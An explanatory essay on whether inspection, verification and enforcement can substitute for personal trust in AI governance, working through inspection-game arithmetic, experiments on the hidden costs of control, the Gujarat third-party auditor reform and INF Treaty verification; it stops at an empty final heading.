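# Can verifiable rules replace trust in AI governance?

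## The argument for rules over personal trust, and its terms

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, company policies and institutions through which people try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it consists of promises. A company may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling access to it, or a government may promise a rival that it will report a serious accident. Whoever receives such a promise needs some reason to rely on it. The reason may be the person who made it, such as a president who seems sincere or a chief executive with a good record. It may also be rules, inspections and penalties that would punish a breach no matter who held the post.

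The idea of relying on rules rather than personal trust goes back at least to David Hume and James Madison, according to the introduction to Russell Sage Foundation's *Whom Can We Trust?*, a collection of social science research. Both looked to institutions for reaching agreements and settling disputes. American nuclear strategists took up a version of the idea around 1960, when they asked what agreements the United States could safely make with the Soviet Union. It is now common in writing on AI. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026), a commentary on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, argues that governments and companies keep publishing principles while the bodies that would test systems, record incidents and compare results across borders get far less attention.

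Sceptics doubt that rules can fully replace trust. An inspector can take a bribe, an enforcer can back down, and whoever wrote the rules can often rewrite them. In their view, rules only change which people the parties have to trust.

### The argument in five steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the case for rules runs like this:

1. A party cannot know a rival's motives well enough to stake its safety on them.
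2. Even a leader whose motives are good may have a change of mind or leave office.
3. Some of the conduct that matters leaves traces that others can observe.
4. Others can punish a violation they observe, heavily enough to outweigh what the violator gained.
5. So rivals can cooperate on the strength of assurance, meaning confidence that compliance pays, without trusting each other's character.

Unknown motives and changing leaders are separate worries, because a negotiator could read the other side's president correctly and still see the agreement fail under a successor. Neither worry is very controversial. Most of the dispute concerns observation and punishment, which are possible for some kinds of conduct and not for others. For example, a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not an intention or a computer file being sent between buildings. The conclusion is only that cooperation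 *can* rest on assurance where the premises hold, which leaves open how often they do.

### Trust, assurance and the words around them

Trust is relying on another party to act well when it could do otherwise, because of a belief about its motives or character. Interpersonal trust is trust in a particular person. Institutional trust is reliance on an organisation or body of rules to work as stated, whoever holds office. Assurance is confidence that a party will comply because rules and incentives make compliance serve its interests, whatever its character.

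Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, built much of his work on the difference between trust and assurance. In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), he and Midori Yamagishi describe assurance as a perception of the incentives that lead a partner to cooperate, and trust as a bias in how someone judges incomplete information about a partner. A shopkeeper who gives credit to a cousin, knowing that the whole family would shun a defaulter, relies on assurance, while one who gives credit to a stranger with an honest face relies on trust. They surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans reported more trust in people in general, while the Japanese considered personal relations more useful in dealing with others. The researchers argue that committed relationships supply assurance, so people in them need less trust. Most of their predictions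 held, though a two-country survey cannot establish that this mechanism produced the difference.

*Trust as a Booster* (Reiersen, 2017) illustrates a drawback of this kind of assurance with a small game-theoretic model based on Yamagishi's idea. In the model, closed networks protect their members from cheats but cut them off from profitable trade in larger markets, and trust helps people leave the network. Rivals that have not yet set up an inspection system face a similar problem, because someone has to move first, before any assurance exists.

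The political theorist Russell Hardin placed trust much closer to self-interest. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, reproduced in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, he says we trust people when we believe they value their relationship with us and so have their own reason to take our interests into account. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His conduct is reliable, but hardly anyone who knew the reason for it would call him trustworthy.

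That objection matters less between rivals than it does in ethics, because a government that wants a missile limit to hold can settle for reliability. The harder problem with Hardin's account here is that valuing a relationship is both a motive and an incentive, which blurs the line between trust and assurance. A workable test is to ask what would make the confidence fail. It is trust if the answer is a change of heart or a change of leader, and assurance if the answer is a lower chance of detection or a smaller penalty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that the philosopher Annette Baier drew a similar line, holding that relying on somebody to behave out of fear does not count as trusting them, however confident one is.

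Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Enforcement is what others do to a party they have found breaking one. An audit is an outsider's examination of an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An audit can be a means of verification, but reporting a failure is not enforcement, and arrangements that look strong as written often provide for nothing beyond the report.

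In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) applies a related distinction to AI. Interpersonal trust grows out of morals and reputation, while what he calls social trust comes from laws and security technologies and amounts to reliability and predictability. A person can ask a friend to carry a package across town or pay the post office to do it. Both work, but only the post office's method can grow into a worldwide delivery company. Schneier thinks that people constantly confuse the two kinds of trust, treating corporations as friends when they are services, and that they will do the same with AI systems that talk like people. He proposes regulating the companies that build and control these systems. He says the laws need a way to recognise violations and penalties large enough to change behaviour, which correspond to the observation and punishment premises above.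 In the essay's first version, from 2023, he also conceded that rules that work at scale have to ignore most of the context, so they lose flexibility and can build in prejudice.

In all of Schneier's examples, a government enforces the rules. A passenger can rely on an airline without knowing the pilot because a state licenses pilots and grounds unsafe aircraft. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so the argument for rules between such rivals needs a different basis.

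### Cooperation between potential enemies

The argument for relying on rules rather than personal trust came from nuclear strategy. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling, an economist then at Harvard, starts from the observation that a Soviet gain was not automatically an American loss, since both countries could lose (Schelling, 2005). Both had an interest in avoiding false alarms, in not letting a third party drag them into war, and in shrinking the advantage of striking first, which made war more likely even when both sides had it. Schelling wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He also suggested that open distrust might help, since two governments that pretend to trust each other may find it hard to see clearly what they have in common. As a precedent, he cited ancient despots who hated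 one another but still exchanged hostages.

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed the idea in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They defined arms control as an enlargement of military strategy, based on the recognition that potential enemies have mutual interests as well as conflicts. Michael Krepon, who quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls it the most widely used definition. The mutual interests were avoiding a war that neither side wanted, cutting the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war came anyway. Arms control in this sense doesn't require fewer weapons, and an agreement could even call for more of a type that was good at surviving an attack and poor at starting one. Krepon also cites a less famous formulation by the strategist Donald Brennan, who asked that arms control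 reduce the hazards of existing policies by more than the risk that the control measures themselves introduce. This test is useful for any inspection scheme, because inspectors see secrets and limits can leave an honest party exposed.

Schelling's own example of assurance was weak. When he wrote, the nuclear powers had stopped testing weapons without a treaty or any right of inspection. He thought the moratorium probably held because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The prospect of American tests had not been enough to deter the Soviet Union. Schelling also noticed that verification methods can become outdated. Between two rounds of talks on a test ban, someone had found a way to muffle underground explosions, which made a ban look harder to police than it had the year before.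 He expected the same to happen in every later case.

### A simple inspection game

Whether the prospect of inspection deters anybody depends on a calculation that fits in a few lines. Take a party that can comply or cheat, and set its payoff from complying at zero. Cheating brings a gain of G if nobody detects it and a loss of L if somebody does. If p is the probability of detection, the expected payoff from cheating is

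(1 − p) × G − p × L

and this falls to zero or below when

p ≥ G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. The inspector can miss four out of five violations and still deter cheating, because the penalty is four times the gain.

Suppose now that a single inspection finds the violation with a probability of only 0.05. The inspector then needs five independent inspections to make cheating unprofitable on average. Four all miss with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, so the chance of detection is 0.185 and cheating still earns 0.7 on average. A fifth raises the chance of detection to 0.226 and lowers the average payoff from cheating to −1.3. Simply adding the probabilities makes four inspections look sufficient, since 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, but that sum double-counts the cases in which two inspections would both find the violation.

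The required effort moves a long way when the assumptions do:

| Situation | Gain G | Loss L | Detection needed | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Others punish only half of detected violations | 10 | 40 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Weak penalty | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Very large prize | 160 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

The second row assumes that a violator who escapes punishment keeps the gain. On that assumption, if others punish fewer than one in five detected violations, cheating is worthwhile even when detection is certain, so better inspection cannot fix the agreement. The last row describes breakout, a secret or sudden move beyond agreed limits that is meant to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. Breakout could also reduce L, because a party that has already won may be beyond punishment. Proposals for an AI agreement therefore focus heavily on the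 response window, the time a party has to act on a rival's violation before it becomes irreversible.

The inspections must be independent, because five visits to the one site that the cheat has cleaned up are worth no more than one. Also, if inspections cost money and everybody complies, the inspector will want to stop visiting, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. Suppose that a visit costs 1 and is worth 10 on average when there is something to find. An inspector free to choose each time will go only when the chance of cheating is at least one in ten, so some cheating will persist. An agreement that obliges the inspector to keep visiting avoids this, as long as somebody keeps funding the visits.

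A deeper difficulty is that G and L are the values the *rival* puts on winning and on punishment. A government that thinks a weapon will save it from destruction may have a G too large for any sanction to outweigh. So the calculation still requires a judgement about motives, but about how much the rival wants to win rather than whether it means well. That is probably easier to judge, since budgets and past behaviour offer some evidence, but premise 1 still applies.

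### What a clean inspection proves

Deterring a cheat and reassuring an honest partner are different tasks. If 20 of 100 parties are cheating, the prior suspicion of any one of them is 0.2. Inspections that detect half of all cheats and never accuse the innocent will catch 10 of the 20 and pass the other 90 parties, 10 of which are cheating. A clean result therefore lowers the suspicion of a party from 0.2 to 10/90, or about 0.11. A second, independent clean result lowers it to 5/85, or about 0.06.

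The five weak inspections that were enough for deterrence do worse. Together they detect a violation with probability 0.226, so they would catch between four and five of the 20 cheats on average, and suspicion of a party that passed all five would still be about 0.16. Inspections that make cheating not worth the risk can therefore still be far too weak to reassure a rival who doubts that the other side has calculated that risk.

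The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial suspicion. An observer who starts at 0.6 and sees the same clean result from the inspection that detects half ends at 0.43, and may reasonably go on arming. Two governments can read the same clean report and draw opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, because the report only adjusts each government's prior, which reflects how much it already trusted the other party.

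The inspection can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest parties, it will accuse 10 cheats and 4 honest parties among the original 100, so nearly three in ten accusations will be wrong. Punishing every accused party would therefore mean punishing 4 that had kept their word.

### Objections, and what defenders reply

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that any measure for making people keep agreements must itself rest on trust at some stage, and that adding further guarantees does not change this. Defenders of rules can accept that some trust will always be needed and still answer that some ways of checking need less of it than others. In arms control, each side can inspect the other, so the inspector would be harmed by a missed violation and already has a reason to look hard. When third parties do the checking,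 several inspectors with different funders can watch the same conduct. Two inspectors who each miss half of all violations will both miss only a quarter if their errors are independent, which they may not be if the inspectors rely on the same documents or fear the same client.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, criticised audits on different grounds in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread through British hospitals, universities and government departments, and he argued that many of them examined an organisation's control systems and paperwork instead of the work itself. Organisations learned to make themselves auditable, and the audits reassured people whether or not they produced knowledge. In the calculation above, a purely ritual audit has a detection probability of zero, so a clean result should not change a reader's suspicion. The harm comes from readers who treat it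 as evidence. But Power's criticism applies more to some audits than others. An inspector who counts missiles is harder to satisfy with paperwork than one who reviews a risk management process, and much of what AI companies promise is closer to the risk management process.

O'Neill also argued that targets and detailed reporting pull professionals away from the purposes of their work and towards whatever the indicator measures, and can damage the trust they were meant to restore. Consistent with this, some laboratory experiments find that people cooperate less when a partner controls them. O'Neill wanted to keep accountability but make it more intelligent, with room for self-government and with independent judges who have the time and experience to assess the work. Her objection seems strongest where goodwill already exists, as it may between a company's safety staff and an outside assessor.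 Hostile governments have less goodwill to lose, and Schelling would say that admitting the distrust is an advantage.

In *Trust: The Social Virtues and the Creation of Prosperity* (1995), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that contracts and commercial law are necessary for a modern economy but work best when people share habits of honesty and reciprocity. People who distrust one another can still cooperate, but they have to negotiate, litigate and enforce every detail, and the expense acts like a tax. If he is right, contracts and laws work least well where people distrust one another, which is also where they are most needed.

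Cook, Hardin and Levi take the opposite view in *Cooperation Without Trust?*. They point to employers who monitor workers and states that enforce contracts between strangers, and they argue that distrust often leads people to build institutions, as it led the founders of the United States to divide power among branches that check one another. They accept that lively civic association and effective government tend to occur together, but they see no clear evidence that the association produces the government. Good government may be what makes people cooperative. They move some way towards Fukuyama, however, by conceding that deep and widespread distrust, well beyond healthy scepticism, can undermine a state's institutions and cause cooperation to break down. Their evidence concerns citizens who share a state. Rivals without a common government may reach that point sooner, because a punishment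 such as trade sanctions works only if enough other countries believe the accusation and join in.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Neither side can win this dispute in general, because the premises hold in some places and fail in others. Four questions bring out the difference in a particular case:

1. **What does anyone check?** The rule may cover the dangerous conduct itself, or only something nearby that is easier to see, such as a document or a declared site.
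2. **Who does the checking?** It matters who pays the checkers, who can dismiss them, and whether they would suffer from a violation that they missed.
3. **What follows a violation?** The answer includes who decides that one has happened, and whether they can act while acting still makes a difference.
4. **What must the parties still take on trust?** Usually this covers whatever the inspectors cannot see, and the people with the power to rewrite the rules or walk away from them.

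## Experiments on control, contracts and paid auditors

In the inspection game, checking changes only the odds of getting caught. O'Neill worried that it also changes the people being inspected, so that someone who would have done more than the rules require does only the minimum. Economists and psychologists have tested this in laboratories, mostly on strangers playing for small sums. A larger field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat examined a different weakness of rules, that inspectors may lie for whoever pays them.

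### The cost of imposing a minimum

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) used a two-player game. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chooses a transfer x, and the principal receives double, so the agent ends with 120 − x and the principal with 2x. A selfish agent transfers nothing if left free, but the principal can impose a minimum transfer before the agent chooses.

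The researchers ran the game in Zurich with minimums of 5, 10 and 20 points, using roughly 70 pairs of students for each. Every agent decided in advance what to do in both situations, which let the researchers compare the same person's transfer with and without control. The averages came out roughly like this:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer when free | Average transfer under control |
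|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 27 | 25 |

Principals did worse when they set a minimum transfer of 5 or 10 than when they left the agent alone, and about as well when they set it at 20. If all the agents had been selfish, control would have raised transfers from zero to the minimum. A minimum of 20 brought in about twice as much as a minimum of 5. A weak minimum was the worst choice because it put off the generous agents and forced very little out of the selfish ones. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

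So control has a benefit, because people who would have given less than the minimum have to give more, and a hidden cost, because generous people give less. The hidden cost seems real, but its size is in doubt. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the tests of the low and medium minimums four times with 476 students in total. Agents again became less generous, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of control. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

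Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their students the original study's questionnaire about imaginary workplaces, and the students reported about as much resentment of control as the original participants had. The researchers then ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and in that version the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to object to control more when objecting costs them nothing, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which professionals say that audits demoralise them.

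Evidence from real work is divided too. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, introduced a control mechanism partway through a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Performance fell on the difficult tasks but not on the simple ones, and mainly among workers who had shown some motivation beyond money. But *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets*, a working paper with data from nearly 3,000 households, reports little sign of harm. Workers in that study returned favours, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

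### After a contract or a penalty ends

An agreement can also affect what the parties believe about each other, which matters once the agreement is gone. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied this in 2002 with a four-round game that Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes. The first player had $8 and could keep it or hand it over. Handing it over tripled it to $24, and the second player could then split the money evenly or keep $20 and return $4. If q is the probability of an even split, a first player who cares only about money should hand over the $8 when

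12q + 4(1 − q) > 8

which means when q is above one half.

The researchers told some of the first players that their partner had opted for a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that the partner had rejected it. All of these players handed over the money while the contract was in force, but only about 40 per cent did once it was gone. Among players who never had a contract, about 86 per cent handed over the money at the start, and the figure did not drop in the third round.

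Malhotra and Murnighan think the players attributed each other's good behaviour to the contract, and so learned nothing about each other. For example, suppose a first player thinks the partner is equally likely to be honourable, and always split evenly, or to be an opportunist, who splits evenly half the time. Without a contract, two even splits raise the probability that the partner is honourable from 0.5 to 0.8, because an opportunist would split evenly twice only a quarter of the time. The probability stays at 0.5 if a binding contract forces both types to split evenly.

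But the contract can't merely have prevented learning. If it had, players who lost it should have behaved like players starting a game without one, 86 per cent of whom handed over the money. Players also heard that their partner had *rejected* the contract, which sounds like a plan to keep the $20, and this is an obvious candidate for what else caused the drop to 40 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when a partner abandons an agreement than when an agreement expires.

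As a remedy, Malhotra and Murnighan suggest non-binding contracts, such as verbal promises, which set out the expected conduct but leave each side room to show that it keeps its word. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper* (2006) offers some support from an experiment with one-off transactions. Players traded more under non-binding contracts than when contracts bound some of them, the reverse of what standard game theory predicts. The non-binding terms guided behaviour especially at the beginning.

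Research has not settled whether contracts between firms weaken or strengthen trust. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) reports that some scholars think contracts crowd out trust, while others think they help it grow by making roles clear and giving partners a chance to learn about each other. The two camps may partly have different clauses in mind, since setting a penalty for late delivery implies some suspicion but naming a person to call about delays does not.

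Psychologists have asked a similar question about penalties using social dilemmas, in which each member of a group gains by holding back, although all of them would do better if everyone contributed. Suppose four people have 10 points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each contributed point returns only half a point to its giver, so selfish players contribute nothing and end with 10 points each instead of the 20 they would have if everyone contributed everything. A fine of more than half a point for every point withheld would make it in each player's interest to contribute.

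Penalties of this sort usually work while they are in place. Yamagishi ran an early experiment on them in 1986. When Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter later let players pay to punish free riders, contributions rose over time. Most later experiments had similar results, though the size of the effect varies a good deal between societies.

A penalty can reduce trust after it is removed. In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) suspected that a penalty makes people think others contribute only out of self-interest. They found that participants who had experienced a sanctioning system later trusted their fellow group members less than participants who had not. They also found that the penalty undermined cooperation when trust had been high to begin with. The experimenters removed the penalty, so a partner's snub can't explain this result, though it might explain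 the one in the contract game.

In two laboratory experiments, Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) also found that cooperation fell significantly after they removed rewards and punishments. A moral appeal induced as much cooperation as the sanctions did, and that cooperation was more likely to last.

A sanctioning system may create the need for itself. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) found that people who already had such a system strongly supported it whatever feedback they received, and were more pessimistic about the group reaching the best outcome. The researchers suggest that introducing sanctions can be irreversible. That seems a lot to conclude from a laboratory session, where nobody has years to rebuild a reputation, but it is a warning about rules meant to be temporary.

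### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the experiments so far, contracts bound everyone who signed them, and no one could transfer less than the required minimum. In practice, rules depend on people to report honestly what they find, and those people often work for the organisation they examine.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm that they hire and pay themselves. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors presumably did not always take them. The regulator believed the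 reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system over two years, together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. They picked half of the plants in each region at random for a reform with four parts:

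1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant could no longer shop around for a lenient one or dismiss one that reported bad news.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An auditor therefore gained nothing by pleasing the plant, and had a better-paid job to lose.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a backcheck was 20 per cent, but not when one would happen.
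4. From the start of the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were, judged by the backchecks.

Towards the end of the experiment, the agency also checked a sample of the plants outside the reform. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

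Some firms audited plants under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms still reported more truthfully where the reform applied than where the plant was paying. This is a very direct demonstration of assurance, because the auditors' character was the same in both places and only the arrangements differed.

A backcheck rate of 20 per cent is likely to catch an auditor who falsifies many readings. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, the probability that none is checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. But backchecks expose false readings only if the agency doing them is honest. The reform moved some of the trust to that agency and to the researchers who hired it, neither of whom had plants as clients.

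The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the reform got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments in the second year helped on their own, but nothing comparable for random assignment or the central pool. A reformer who copied only the central pool might get much less than 80 per cent. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

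### Rivals with little goodwill to lose

In the laboratory, control was harmful because it discouraged people who would otherwise have been generous, so the harm depends on how many such people there are. In the worst case in Falk and Kosfeld's game, every generous agent responds to control by giving only the required minimum. The principal then gets the minimum from everybody, and control helps whenever that minimum is larger than the average agents would have given freely. If six in ten agents would give 40 points and the rest nothing, the average is 24, and a minimum of 20 loses the principal 4 points per agent. If only three in ten would give 40, the average is 12, and the same minimum gains 8 points per agent. Two governments that each expect the other to arm in secret would show almost no voluntary restraint, so even a weak limit should be an improvement.

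How the parties impose a control also matters. The hidden cost disappeared when experimenters let the players agree informally on what each would do and made the binding minimum apply to both. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, a working paper, reports that the costs are smaller when impersonal rules impose the restriction. Both findings favour the usual design of an arms control treaty, in which the limits and inspections apply to both sides. They give less support to a government that wants to inspect its rival without being inspected itself.

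An AI company's safety staff may have more goodwill to lose than enemies who inspect each other, and their work is difficult and hard to specify. In Herz and Zihlmann's experiment, the people whose performance suffered were motivated and doing hard tasks, so a clumsy audit could do more harm inside a company than an inspection does between enemies.

Sanctions can still do harm when trust is low, however. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) gave players an alternative way to defect. When players did not expect the others to cooperate, the sanction left the group worse off. For rivals this may be the more relevant danger, because a treaty that limits one weapon may push a suspicious government towards another, possibly worse, that the treaty doesn't mention. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative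 Behavior in Organizations*, add that the harm from sanctions depends partly on how far people trust the authority imposing them, which between rival states will often be the rival itself.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory market in which principals and agents traded under different levels of trust and with different means of enforcing contracts. Better enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade when trust was high, but more trust brought no improvement when the conditions for enforcement were poor. They argue that trust, meaning people's initial beliefs about each other, determines which of several stable patterns of behaviour a group settles into. For instance, a promised bonus motivates an agent only if the agent expects the principal to pay it. If sanctions relief works the same way, a government that doubts it will receive the relief has little reason to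 comply. This weakens the idea that rules are most useful where trust is lowest, though some enforcement, such as destroying a missile in front of the other side's inspectors, doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise later.

The results on contracts and penalties apply to rivals in a milder form. Rivals have no trust to lose, but years of compliance under tight inspection would give them little evidence of how the other side would behave without it. Looser inspection would give them more, since complying when one could probably have cheated unnoticed is some evidence of trustworthiness, but it would also deter less cheating. Negotiators who hope that a treaty will eventually make itself unnecessary therefore face a trade-off between deterring cheating and learning whether the other side can be trusted.

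Gujarat's reform would be easier to apply to AI companies than to national governments. A high court had ordered the audits, and a plant that refused one could lose its water and electricity. A government could impose the same four parts on AI companies that choose and pay their own evaluators, if it could find enough competent evaluators to assign at random. Two rival governments have no authority above them to run the central pool. They could fund a joint inspectorate, but its budget would then come from the governments it inspects, and either could stop paying.

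## The INF Treaty: inspection and personal diplomacy, 1987–2019

Rival governments can inspect each other instead of funding a joint inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union did so under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. Scholars still disagree about how much credit belongs to the inspections and how much to the two leaders' relationship.

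### What the treaty banned and how each side checked

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets throughout Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided both to station new American missiles in Europe and to seek limits on such weapons. The eventual treaty banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, but did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. The United States and the Soviet Union had three years from June 1988 to destroy the banned missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the total as 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. Both sides kept the warheads and, according to the Center for Arms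 Control and Non-Proliferation, could adapt them for weapons outside the treaty.

Verification began with each side declaring how many missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them. The other side then sent teams to count them. American teams had to complete 133 of these baseline inspections within 60 days, according to the US government's official history.

Short-notice inspections followed, up to 20 a year for each side at first and 10 a year by the end. According to a Soviet account in the Federation of American Scientists history, inspectors landed in the host country before saying which site they wanted to see. They had up to 24 hours to name it, the hosts then had nine hours to get them there, and the inspection could last another 24 hours. In the meantime, the hosts had to stop any missiles from leaving the site.

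Inspectors also watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles. Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspectors, reports in *The INF Treaty* that his team had complete access to the first Soviet missile before it was destroyed. The Soviet Union had declared 654 SS-20s and destroyed the last of them in May 1991.

The hardest technical problem was at Votkinsk, a town near the Ural Mountains, where a missile plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage, so a closed canister leaving the plant could have held either. Up to 30 Americans lived outside the gates and checked the vehicles that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans had an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, without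 opening the canister or revealing much else about the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the inspectors' second method, a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads, which were arranged differently.

Both countries also kept watching each other from a distance with satellites and other national technical means. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal missiles from them. For the first three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of its SS-25 shelters and drive the launchers outside so that satellites could photograph them.

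By the time inspections ended on 31 May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the U.S. State Department. Nearly all of these inspections checked the other side's declarations, and none could rule out a missile hidden elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they owned SS-23s, a missile type the treaty banned. Moscow had supplied them before the signing. The treaty bound only the two superpowers, so American inspectors had no right to search the East German army's bases. The chapter *Implementing the INF-Treaty* says that the smaller countries on both sides later destroyed their missiles by their own decision, outside the treaty's procedures.

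### Did trust make inspection acceptable?

At the signing, Reagan summed up the treaty with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) consider two ways trust and verification could be related. Verification may be a substitute for trust, in which case governments demand more of it the less they trust each other. Or it may depend on trust, because letting in a rival's inspectors is risky and a leader will do it only if he expects the rival not to take advantage. Wheeler et al. argue for the second view, and hold that Gorbachev would not have accepted the inspections if he had not come to believe that Reagan meant well.

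The order of events matters for this argument:

| Date | Relations between the leaders | Soviet position on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | First meeting, in Geneva. Both pledge not to seek military superiority | Opposed, as for decades |
| January 1986 | Washington rejects Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | Still opposed |
| Summer 1986 | Gorbachev remains disappointed in Reagan's response | Accepts on-site inspection of conventional forces at talks in Stockholm |
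| October 1986 | The leaders nearly agree in Reykjavik to abolish nuclear weapons, but fail over US missile defence | Accepts intrusive inspection of INF missiles in principle |
| April 1987 | Gorbachev accuses the US administration of "extortion" | Proposes very intrusive inspection at the same meeting |
| June 1987 | No new summit | Accepts inspection of missile factories and stores |

Wheeler and colleagues have good evidence that Gorbachev's opinion of Reagan improved. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev said that after Reykjavik, Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan in his inner circle as he had before. But Gorbachev accepted inspectors at Stockholm before Reykjavik, and Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) dates the agreement in principle on INF inspections to Reykjavik itself. So he had begun to accept inspectors before the meeting that did most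 to change his mind about Reagan. Wheeler and colleagues concede that nobody can say whether he would have accepted them at Stockholm if he had not met Reagan in Geneva.

Some of the evidence for trust comes from memoirs. Gorbachev's memoir calls his April 1987 meeting with the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, a "milestone", but at the time he told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the military-industrial complex. Hindsight may have led him to overstate the growth of confidence in his later recollections.

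The risks Gorbachev took are the stronger evidence. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed inspections, and Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator at Stockholm of treason. Gorbachev kept making concessions in 1987 although the Americans offered nothing equivalent. He also had reason to doubt that Reagan could keep his promises, since the Republicans had lost the Senate and the Iran-Contra scandal was weakening the presidency. Had the talks failed, his opponents at home could have used the concessions against him. Washington gave him mostly restraint. According to Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, the administration would not try to undermine the Soviet system, would keep negotiating despite quarrels over other issues, and would not boast about Soviet concessions.

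Even so, Wheeler and colleagues do not think trust could have replaced the inspections. Some people in each government remained deeply suspicious of the other country's leader, and neither Reagan nor Gorbachev could have won them over without strict verification. At most, then, trust between the two leaders helped bring about an agreement that had to work for people who did not share that trust.

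### Wheeler's theory of trust between enemies

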